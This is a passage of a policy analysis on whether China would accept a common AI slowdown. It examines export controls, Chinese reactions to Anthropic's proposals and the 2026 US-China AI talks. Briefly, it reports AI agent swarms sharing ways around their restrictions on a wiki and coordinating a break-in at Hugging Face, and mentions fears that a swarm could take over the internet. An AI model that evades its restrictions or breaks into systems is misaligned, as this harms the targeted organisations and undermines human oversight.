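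Whether China would lose by such a freeze depends on how its leaders expect the race to end. Suppose, in made-up units, that winning is worth 10 to China, losing is worth −10, and a permanent but modest lag is worth −2. China should then prefer the freeze if it puts its chance of winning below 40%. The answer changes if Chinese leaders think the race might destroy everyone. If the race has a one-in-four chance of ending in a disaster worth −50 to China, the freeze is better even if China is certain to win whenever the race ends safely. The frozen lead is therefore a powerful objection for a confident government that does not much fear superintelligence, but a fairly weak one for a government that does. We can't tell from official Chinese statements about loss of control which kind of government Beijing is.

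Supporters of common rules can concede that a new reason changes little by itself, because they propose that the enforcers accept the same limit, which would be a major sacrifice. Suppose a sincere government would always stop its own companies' most advanced work, while one bent on containment would do so only one time in ten. The analysts who were 80% sure of containment should then become only about 29% sure if they saw a government do this. Cai similarly thinks shared guardrails could prevent the security dilemma from spiraling.

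Recent events would also make it harder to describe a common rule as aimed at China. Imran Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), cites two incidents involving agents built by OpenAI, an American company. In one, a swarm of agents took over an abandoned German wiki and posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways around their restrictions. In the other, nearly 700 agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was to blame for either, so a rule written in response would first restrict American companies.

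Some evidence suggests that Beijing would distinguish universal rules from containment. Yuyuantantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, often signals official thinking. In an August post, it demanded that Washington prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any substantive talks, Bloomberg reports. A common rule could meet that demand in a way that export controls cannot. But the post also described the "control" that Washington proposes as a way to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. The demand also does not help a coalition of middle powers, whose members would have little advanced AI work to give up.

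In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept the premise that its own progress is the problem. This may be the harder obstacle, because a halt assumes that everyone's progress is the problem, including China's.

### Leverage before agreement

McGuire led policy on China and AI at the National Security Council under President Biden, and was earlier the State Department's lead expert on arms control policy with Russia. He published his proposal shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. It pairs narrow talks on AI safety with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. He gives almost no weight to how China would feel about the pressure.

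McGuire thinks Beijing's main fear is falling further behind the United States, rather than terrorists with dangerous models. He puts the gap at eight months and says China believes it can catch up. He therefore expects China to refuse any limit that would prevent this, and to use safety talks to ask for chips. He thinks this is what happened in Geneva in May 2024, at the only official round of AI talks under Biden. Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls. If China did sign an agreement now, he argues, nobody could verify its compliance and it would probably break the agreement.

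McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen the controls and hope China behaves well once it has caught up. It could wait for a fright like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before that crisis, and nine months after it they signed two agreements. But Chinese leaders have no such memory, he notes, and waiting for one means risking a disaster. He prefers the third option, which is to close the loopholes in the export controls. By his estimate, China will make only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms will. Chinese companies get much of the rest of their computing power through legal purchases, smuggling and renting chips abroad.

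By McGuire's standard, the May summit could have succeeded without any safety agreement, as long as the talks avoided export controls and the American lead in AI grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even modest ones. China would have little leverage in those negotiations, but he expects it would keep the resulting deal for fear that superior American models could detect cheating and that Washington would punish it.

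Others share parts of this view. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had as large a lead as the United States did. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release products before making them safe. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* is more sceptical about any eventual deal, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", the measure older treaties used to limit fleets. MIRI's draft does propose counting chips and the FLOP used in training, though inspectors would first have to find the chips.

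The Geneva talks are weaker evidence for McGuire than they seem. In 2024 the controls were in force and China could do nothing to end them, so its diplomats naturally complained about them. That doesn't show how they would have responded to an offer to lift the controls. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* accepts that the talks made no meaningful progress and that critics may be right about Beijing's motives, but adds that China has since paid more attention to AI risks and that the two countries have made limited agreements before.

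The plan also needs time, and China would use that time too. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) describes an incentive for Chinese policymakers to commit further to a fully self-reliant chip supply chain, and Beijing has already turned away American chips it could have had. If domestic production grows quickly enough, the pressure will produce a smaller gap and a more hostile China. McGuire would answer that this is why Washington should close the loopholes now.

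Advocates of a halt face a more basic difficulty, because the United States can double its lead only by continuing to build more capable AI, which they want everyone to stop doing. McGuire also wants to end with limits on both countries, but only after a race that could perhaps last years. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends exploring a joint slowdown instead. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby goes further. In an interview with The Wire China, quoted by Domino Theory, he said Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact. His proposal would let China end the controls by changing its AI policy, which it has never been able to do.

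Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts much of the reasoning behind tighter controls. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he criticises a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic imagined two versions of 2028, one where the United States has a commanding lead and another where China keeps pace and authoritarian governments lead in AI. To secure the American lead, Anthropic asked for more effort to keep restricted chips from Chinese laboratories. Ding lists seven assumptions that he thinks the company never justifies, including that AI will transform the world within about two years, that armies and businesses will adopt new models almost at once, and that China would be better at using AI if its models were merely close to American ones.

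Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that each took a long time to spread. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communication, transport and supply rather than dramatic weapons. China tends to adopt technology slowly, and its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI spreads at this pace, the controls have plenty of time to backfire, as China develops its own high-end chips and supply chains move beyond the reach of later controls.

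Advocates of a halt should be careful about using this argument, because a coalition has less reason to coerce anyone today if powerful AI will take a decade or more to matter. Ding admits that AI might spread faster than earlier technologies, especially if it speeds up its own development. Advocates of a halt fear that possibility most, but he gives it only a short paragraph.

A footnote of Ding's is more useful to them. He is not convinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if it becomes useful to verify agreements with features built into chips that let outsiders check how the chips are used. China might accept such features as part of a deal if it buys chips from abroad, but it has much less reason to let anyone else build them into chips it has had to design itself. Ding allows that the controls may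 still be justified despite this harm to cooperation, and asks their supporters to acknowledge it.

### Agreement before obligation

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, focuses more on when Washington applies pressure than on how it justifies it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) recounts that after the two presidents agreed in May to restart official AI talks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American models. Politicians in Washington accused Chinese firms of copying capabilities from American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's Commerce Ministry complained of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao warns that such a cycle could undermine the talks. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions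 or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and to act consistently with their stated aims.

Xiao (2026) argued in an earlier article, *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, that if Washington treats China only as a rival in AI, it narrows the room for cooperation on risks both countries face. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, her colleague Sun (2026) hopes that talking about shared risks could turn the two countries from "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers". He wants them to find red lines that both can accept. Cai sets a similar condition, saying that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone.

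None of these scholars rules out obligations. They want the two sides to agree on an agenda first and to begin with steps that require little of either side, such as emergency contact points, reports of AI incidents and common ways to test models. Xiao suggests voluntary lists of forbidden cyber activities, which is about as close as she comes to proposing a limit.

If this view is right, it is a bigger problem for a halt coalition than for the American controls. A government could postpone a new export rule until after a summit, but a coalition that penalises China until it joins would have to keep its sanctions in place throughout the negotiation. Publishing generous terms would not help if China had no part in writing them.

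Some evidence suggests that patient talks can succeed. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, took part in unofficial discussions of military AI. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), he says that years of such dialogue made possible Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, recalls using such meetings to float ideas for restoring military contacts that China had cut off in 2022.

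But the timing of two agreements counts against the view that sanctions and talks are incompatible. Biden and Xi reached the nuclear agreement two years into the chip controls. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, only weeks after Washington had threatened sanctions on Chinese AI companies. So pressure does not stop Beijing from making agreements that require it to give up little. Nobody has tested whether it would agree to give up much, with or without pressure.

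Supporters of common rules would add that waiting for consent gives a veto to the government in the least hurry. The two governments went two years without official talks on AI, and Xiao faults Beijing for not setting out a public agenda for the new round. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If superintelligence may arrive sooner than that, contact points and testing standards will not be enough. From this point of view, the best design would let China help write the rules and reserve pressure for countries that later refuse them, which is roughly what MIRI proposes. That design does not settle what to do if China refuses at the start.

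### Where the camps really part

Much of this dispute is about values and how soon superintelligence might come, and no study of Chinese behaviour will settle those questions. Four of the disagreements are more factual.

- Do Chinese commentators separate safety from containment? The Global Times treated Amodei's appeal as containment in disguise, whereas a commentary from Fudan University presented Anthropic's idea of a pause as a conditional step for laboratories in several countries, subject to verification. If only a few specialists make the distinction, a common rule will have trouble being heard as one.
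- What did China do when other countries pressed it to join earlier regimes? McGuire calls its record of keeping arms control commitments poor. Those who favour common rules need cases in which China joined under pressure and then largely complied.
- Do people react more to the stated reason for a penalty or to the country that imposes it? Real disputes tend to change both together, so experiments that vary one at a time are a better guide, at least to public opinion.
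- Can Beijing believe that the penalties would end if it joined? McGuire doubts that China would keep its promises, and Washington's stop-and-start chip sales give Chinese officials reason to doubt American ones.

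## How Chinese officials and scholars answered safety appeals and export controls

Since 2022, Chinese officials and scholars have responded to American chip controls, to accusations that Chinese companies copied American models, to two proposals from Anthropic for slowing AI down, and to the prospect of regular AI talks with Washington. They were harshest about penalties and accusations against China, and milder about proposals that contained neither. Supporters of common rules would hope for this pattern, but the milder replies were to proposals that put no pressure on China, so they cannot show how Beijing would react to pressure it could end by joining such rules.

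### Who speaks for China

Xi's speeches carry the most weight because every ministry has to work within them. Statements by Wang Yi, the country's top diplomat, come next. Ministry spokespeople usually state official positions in a few prepared sentences at a press conference. These are a good guide to the general line but not to what officials think of a particular proposal.

The ministries also have different jobs. The Foreign Ministry manages relations with other governments, while the Commerce Ministry helps run China's own export controls, so it can act on a threat. The Ministry of State Security handles counterintelligence. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in an essay published in September 2026 that "hostile forces" might use AI against China's political and ideological security, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). His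 warning is part of the government's view of AI risk, but it reflects his ministry's role.

*People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper, and Xinhua is the state news agency. Both publish official texts as well as commentary, so a text's author matters more than its publisher. Global Times is a tabloid under *People's Daily*, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) notes, and its editorials tend to be more combative than official statements. The editorials show what the authorities will allow, and often what they like, but they don't set policy. In October, Global Times also carried a Xinhua report of Wang Yi's remarks on AI, which are much closer to policy.

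Scholars have the least authority, but they give reasons, and they sometimes concede things that officials do not. Cai Cuihong, the Fudan University professor who warns of a security dilemma, is deputy director of the university's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. In an interview the center published as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai said that American pressure would not necessarily make Chinese AI stronger. Costs would rise first, domestic substitutes would follow, and a leap in capability might come only after a long process. Cai added that the pressure might "entrench the technology gap" if Chinese firms just duplicated one another's work.

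Agreement among these officials and scholars is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all work under the same Party. Five similar articles may reflect one decision about what to print. Censorship also removes some opinions. In September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, imagined two futures with superhuman AI in a viral blog post. He cut short the passage about the happier one, communism, because he feared the rest would not get past the censors (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). If a Chinese researcher favoured an international halt that the government opposed, outsiders might never read about it.

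### Language that predates the proposals

Chinese officials had settled on most of their vocabulary for AI rules well before Anthropic proposed a pause. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a year after the first American chip controls, and the document reflects that dispute. In it, the government claimed that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

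In July 2025 China followed this with a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which again gave the United Nations a central role and listed respect for sovereignty among its principles. It also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted the organisation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, saying it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". By then the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Xi's objection in July 2026 to "overstretching" national security therefore added little new, though it came from China's top leader.

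Officials still use this language when they talk about cooperation. On 28 September 2026 a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether AI talks between China and the United States would be enough to govern AI globally. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo was willing to keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain "the main channel".

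A halt agreement would meet some of these demands and conflict with others. Equal limits would address the complaint about putting one country's security above that of others, and negotiating at the UN would suit Guo. But a group of chip exporters that penalised outsiders would look very much like an exclusive group. Any halt would also be hard to reconcile with an equal right to develop AI, because it would keep states equal by having them all give up some development.

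The phrases are vague enough that officials can choose which ones apply. Beijing could call a coalition's penalties collective enforcement if it liked the coalition, or call the same coalition a closed bloc if it didn't. So the phrases are a weak guide to which side China would take, though they show how it would argue.

Cai's advice about middle powers suggests a way China could resist without angry words. Cai thinks that France, Japan, Germany, South Korea and the Netherlands fear losing their room for choice as AI becomes concentrated in two countries. Cai advises China to offer them cheap open models and joint research, so that it becomes "one option by which they reduce dependence on a single source". Cai was not discussing a halt, but Beijing could make the same offer to any government considering joining a coalition against it. A coalition that needs a fifth of the world economy to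 start would struggle to do so if it lost many of them.

### Accusations, orders and appeals

Apart from the chip controls, the longest dispute of 2026 was over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to Fudan University, the White House science office in April accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The office wanted agencies and AI companies to share intelligence and coordinate their defences. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance answered in May, in *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), that distillation was a widely accepted technique in the industry.

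The accusation returned in September, when the FBI and two other American security agencies issued a joint advisory describing "aggressive, malicious" efforts by Chinese developers. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", KPBS reports. The ministry thus disputed both the facts and the motive. When it replies to chip controls, it has fewer facts to dispute, because nobody denies that the controls exist, so it objects to the principle.

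The June order cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models without singling out China. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, an opinion article in China Daily, still described it as an echo of Cold War tactics. Their reaction suggests that broad wording may not be enough to prevent resentment if a rule exempts the country that made it.

AI employees made a separate appeal in July in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei (2026) linked to in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The signatories could not penalise China or admit it to anything, so we could learn little from any reaction by Beijing about how it responds to pressure.

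| Sender and measure | Was China named as a danger? | Penalty | Path to membership | Was the US side bound? | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department: chip controls since 2022 | Yes | Loss of advanced chips and machines | None | No | Officials allege abuse of national security and threaten countermeasures |
| White House: distillation memo, April 2026 | Yes | None yet; shared defences against copying | None | No | Fudan scholars call the technique widely accepted |
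| Anthropic: verified pause, June 2026 | No; needed as a participant | None | None, only a joint pause | Only if others paused too | Fudan scholars doubt verification and Anthropic's motives |
| US Commerce Department: order on two models, June 2026 | No; covered all foreigners | Loss of access | None | No | China Daily article compares it to the Cold War |
| AI employees: "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Unclear | None | None | No | No official reply known |
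| US security agencies: distillation advisory, September 2026 | Yes | None in itself | None | No | Commerce Ministry calls the claims groundless and alleges monopoly |
| Dario Amodei: essay, September 2026 | Yes | Continued chip controls | None | Slower pace, with the US lead kept | "Fearmongering"; "Cold War playbook" |
| Trump and Xi: AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | None in itself | Not needed; both are founders | Neither side accepted a limit | Willing to talk; wants rules that apply globally |

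China could not have ended a penalty in any of these cases by meeting published terms. Anthropic's June proposal was the only one that would have stopped American and Chinese developers under the same conditions.

The replies nevertheless follow a pattern. When Americans accused China or wanted to deny it something, Chinese officials and commentators alleged abuse, monopoly or a new Cold War. When Americans did neither, Chinese scholars discussed whether their ideas would work, and officials said they were willing to talk. This is some evidence that Chinese officials don't interpret every American mention of AI safety as an attempt at containment.

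Differences in tone between these replies are not strong evidence, because different people answered different proposals. A university research office will usually sound calmer than a tabloid, whatever the subject. Comparing replies from the same source is more useful. Fudan's centre described the distillation accusations as a "crackdown" in May, and a month later it analysed Anthropic's pause largely as a practical problem. Guo spoke of confrontation on 14 September and of cooperation two weeks later. Both comparisons point the same way, but Xi had personally agreed to the AI dialogue by the time of Guo's second answer, so a spokesman could hardly have criticised it.

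### Amodei's essay and the "Cold War playbook"

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He had become convinced that AI companies had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's swarm of agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking into account how hard it is to verify compliance. He said the steps did not have to happen strictly in that order.

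The plan differed from a halt agreement in ways that would matter to Beijing. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and said it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". A Chinese reader who objected that equal limits freeze an American advantage could cite the second statement, which presents keeping that advantage as a benefit of the plan.

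Amodei asked the United States to keep its chip controls and "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against smuggling and against Chinese use of data centres abroad. If China took the lead in AI, he warned, America and every other country would be in "grave danger". According to KPBS, he also acknowledged that slowing AI globally would require cooperation with China.

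Global Times answered the next day with an editorial. According to ABC Color, the editorial listed three measures as Amodei's real agenda: the ban on chips and chipmaking machines, a campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. It accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a slowdown. It also accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to extracts in NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

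The Global Times editorial describes the measures fairly but is unfair about Amodei's motive. He asked for the chip controls openly, so "hidden agenda" is an odd description. If he had cared only about holding China back, he would have had little reason to invite outside evaluators into his own company or to ask American competitors to slow down. He might well be sincere about the dangers of both AI and China, as many Americans are, but Global Times treated his concern about China as proof that his concern about AI was insincere.

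Even so, the paper accepted that AI might escape control. It argued that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". This argument is convenient for a Chinese newspaper, but it would be harder to make against an agreement that China could join.

The Foreign Ministry's reply on Monday is more authoritative and harder to interpret. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo said fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and called for the "open and inclusive development of AI". An American public radio report published by KPBS presents this as an answer to Amodei's warnings about China. Xinhua mentions neither the chip controls nor the warning about a Chinese lead, and reports that Guo was speaking after some heads of AI companies had called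 for a slowdown.

Those accounts suggest two different objections. If Guo meant fearmongering about China, Beijing might be more open to a common rule without such warnings. If he meant fearmongering about AI, Beijing was rejecting the case for slowing down at all, and a fairer version of the plan would not help much. His words fit either reading, and he may have chosen them for that reason.

On the same Monday, Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reports. He and a Chinese state newspaper each saw a plot to hold back their own country. Anyone trying to lead a halt coalition would evidently face suspicion of a slowdown in both Washington and Beijing.

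Amodei was also one of the least persuasive people to make this appeal to China. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Senate that in September 2025 the company had barred businesses majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models anywhere in the world, and that the Chinese Communist Party sought "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies. Fudan University discussed Anthropic's May paper on protecting the American lead alongside the White House memo on distillation and a bill in Congress to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

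This history also affected opinion outside official outlets. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote in his September post that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”* reports that Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who wants Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI safety, linked Amodei's position to commercial pressure from cheap Chinese models. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, is a weak source for Chinese scholarship, but if it reported her view accurately, Amodei lost one of the Chinese specialists most likely to sympathise with him.

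Liu's reason for working on AI gives advocates of a halt more hope. He expected AI to match his own specialised programming within a year, and this grieved him. But he wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same systems anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". People who feel trapped in a race have a reason to want everyone to stop together. Liu did not draw this conclusion himself, and he wanted frontier AI to be open and cheap, which is different from wanting less of it.

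American critics also noticed the tension in Amodei's position. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with him that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wanted. Amodei has kept both parts of his argument. In a second essay on 30 November, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using powerful new models to build their successors. He also called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

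### What Fudan's scholars said about a verified pause

Three months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had suggested something closer to a common rule. In a report of 4 June, it warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, and proposed that leading laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, subject to effective verification. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind. Five researchers at Fudan's centre responded on 17 June in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They took the proposal to mean that both the United States and China would have to take part.

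The Fudan researchers did not accuse Anthropic of trying to contain China, and went no further than warning that a pause led by companies could become a rhetorical tool in competition between states. Their main practical objection was that a pause would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for missile silos, they argued, but would struggle to detect secret AI training in a private data centre or an improvement in an algorithm. Eight American technology firms had agreed in May to put their AI on classified military networks, which would make inspection harder still. New models also appear every few weeks or months, so the technology might change several times while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of small companies, universities and open-source developers would remain outside any deal among the largest laboratories.

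They also distrusted the timing. On 1 June, a week after investors valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. It proposed the pause three days later and released two new models on 9 June. The researchers noted that Amodei had not signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic had said only vaguely that it was willing to take part in this one. They thought the report worked as an advertisement, since the figures that showed the danger of Anthropic's models also showed investors how good the models were.

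Their third complaint concerned Anthropic's work for the U.S. government. They cited a newspaper report that the company had sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency use its Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers said these limits mainly protected the American public. If safety were a universal principle, they argued, Anthropic would restrict more of the dangerous military uses that affect other countries.

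The researchers borrowed much of this from Americans. They quoted David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, on Anthropic's self-interest, and the scientist Gary Marcus on the weakness of its evidence. They also reported that the Trump administration had not supported the pause. Faced with a safety proposal that carried no penalty, these Chinese scholars raised mostly the same doubts that a Western sceptic might.

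Chinese writers often attribute American AI policy to commercial motives, however, and this charge may serve some of the same purposes as accusations of containment do elsewhere. Fudan University found the same overlap with business interests in another policy essay that Amodei published in June. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, quoted in East View Press' *AI for Good*, said that American lobbying groups smeared China's AI industry to bring about sanctions and protect American firms' market share.

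Some of these objections would be weaker if governments proposed the pause instead of a company. A government has no shares to sell, and the Fudan researchers wrote that companies' initiatives were unlikely to solve global safety problems without state enforcement. Verification would still be a problem, though counting chips, as MIRI proposes, would make it easier. The complaint about defence ties would get worse if the United States led the coalition, because every American administration has closer ties to the military than Anthropic does. That complaint would apply less to a group of middle powers.

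The researchers were most pessimistic about governments. No state, they wrote, "is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". If Chinese officials agree, the tone of a proposal matters less than its supporters hope. Beijing might consider a verified pause respectable but still decline because it assumes nobody would keep it.

### Neither proposal combined a limit with a way in

Testing the optimistic view would require governments that had accepted a limit themselves, penalised countries outside it, and published the terms for ending the penalties. Anthropic's June proposal had a common limit but no penalty, so China had nothing to resent. Amodei's September essay had a penalty, but as the head of a company he could not have offered China membership of anything. Both camps would therefore have predicted Fudan's calm reply to the proposal and the angry reply to the essay.

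Comparing the two episodes can't answer the question either, because more than one thing changed between them. Between June and September, the proposal gained a warning about China, a request for chip controls and an explicit promise to preserve the American lead. A few days before the essay appeared, American security agencies had also accused Chinese companies of copying. Different people replied in each episode, too.

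The two episodes suggest that a halt coalition should avoid singling out China. Global Times based its case almost entirely on the parts of the essay that did so. A coalition that wanted a better reception would have to leave out the warning about a Chinese lead and any promise to protect an American one, though some of its American supporters would find both omissions hard to accept. It would have to keep the chip controls, because they would be its main penalty, but attach them to terms that China could meet.

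### Talks between the governments

In September Trump and Xi scheduled their AI dialogue for November, but neither accepted a limit. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he was also reluctant to share much, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean the talks are about a halt.

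On 23 October, Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, made the Chinese statement most encouraging to advocates of common rules. He said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards" so that AI would serve common security, according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

"Globally-applicable" rules would cover American companies, which export controls never do. "Jointly discuss" means that China expects to help write the rules, and a middle-powers coalition that presented a finished text would not meet that expectation, however fair the text was. Wang did not say what the rules should contain. He spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, and rules on testing or labelling would fit his words as easily as a limit on training.

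His proposal is also somewhat at odds with the official preference for the UN, because developing countries whose support Beijing seeks will have little say if the two strongest AI powers settle the rules between them. Guo's position is that bilateral talks can go on while the UN remains the main channel. This allows China to use whichever forum suits it, so a coalition could not be sure of satisfying Beijing by choosing either one.

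Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue more concretely on 10 November, telling his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The agenda includes nothing that a halt would have to restrict. Cai had recommended much the same list in August and did not expect cooperation on advanced chips or the core abilities of models.

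Six days after Bessent's speech, the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule, and China objected. On 19 November, Xi met Trump at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports that he also asked the wider group of leaders for closer cooperation on AI and cross-border data flows.

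The meeting produced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and that Xi's remark about managing disagreements was a veiled reference to the new American measures. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States had to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

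So Beijing kept talking about AI safety three days after a new chip rule and did not, at least in public, make the dialogue conditional on Washington withdrawing the rule. As with the earlier agreements, though, China gives up almost nothing by taking part, and the dialogue gives its officials a regular occasion to complain about chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute summarized Beijing's question on American public radio in September: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" So far, the cooperation consists of a hotline and an exchange of testing methods.

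### Anger and goodwill for an audience

Some of the anger in Chinese public statements is habit. *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (Global Times, 2025) appeared in March 2025, after the United States added 80 companies to an export list. Much of the same headline would have fit the newspaper's editorial on Amodei eighteen months later. When a newspaper uses the word "containment" for both an export list and an essay on AI safety, readers cannot tell from the word alone whether it resents the two equally. What the writers attack, such as chips and exclusion, is a safer guide than how angry they sound.

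Warnings about AI can also be strategic. AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, a sharply critical American commentary, attacks Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to a discussion of AI in Congress. It connects the event to what it describes as covert Chinese efforts to stir up opposition to American AI and data centres. If China does this, some Chinese warnings about AI may be meant to slow down only Americans. But Zeng has also warned his own country about human extinction, and official guidance inside China covers loss of control. The government would have little reason to alarm its own engineers if it were only pretending to be concerned.

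Public warmth is also an unreliable guide to resentment. In Shenzhen, Xi broke decades of precedent by greeting Trump at the airport. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best hope. Any officials who were furious about the chip rule therefore had good reason to hide it that week. If a coalition of smaller countries imposed the same penalty, Chinese officials could benefit from exaggerating their anger to frighten a few members into leaving.

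## How China responded to nuclear and missile rules written by others

Between 1963 and 2004, foreign governments pressed China to stop testing nuclear weapons, control its nuclear exports, and follow missile export guidelines that it had no part in writing. They sometimes penalised it for refusing and sometimes admitted it as a member. These episodes are the nearest precedents in security policy for pressure to join a halt agreement. Their main weakness as precedents is that most of the rules limited what China could sell, and only the two test bans limited what it could build for itself, as a halt would.

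### The test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The three governments accepted the ban themselves, so it fits the definition of a universal rule. But they already had the bomb and could go on testing underground, while China was still fifteen months from its first test.

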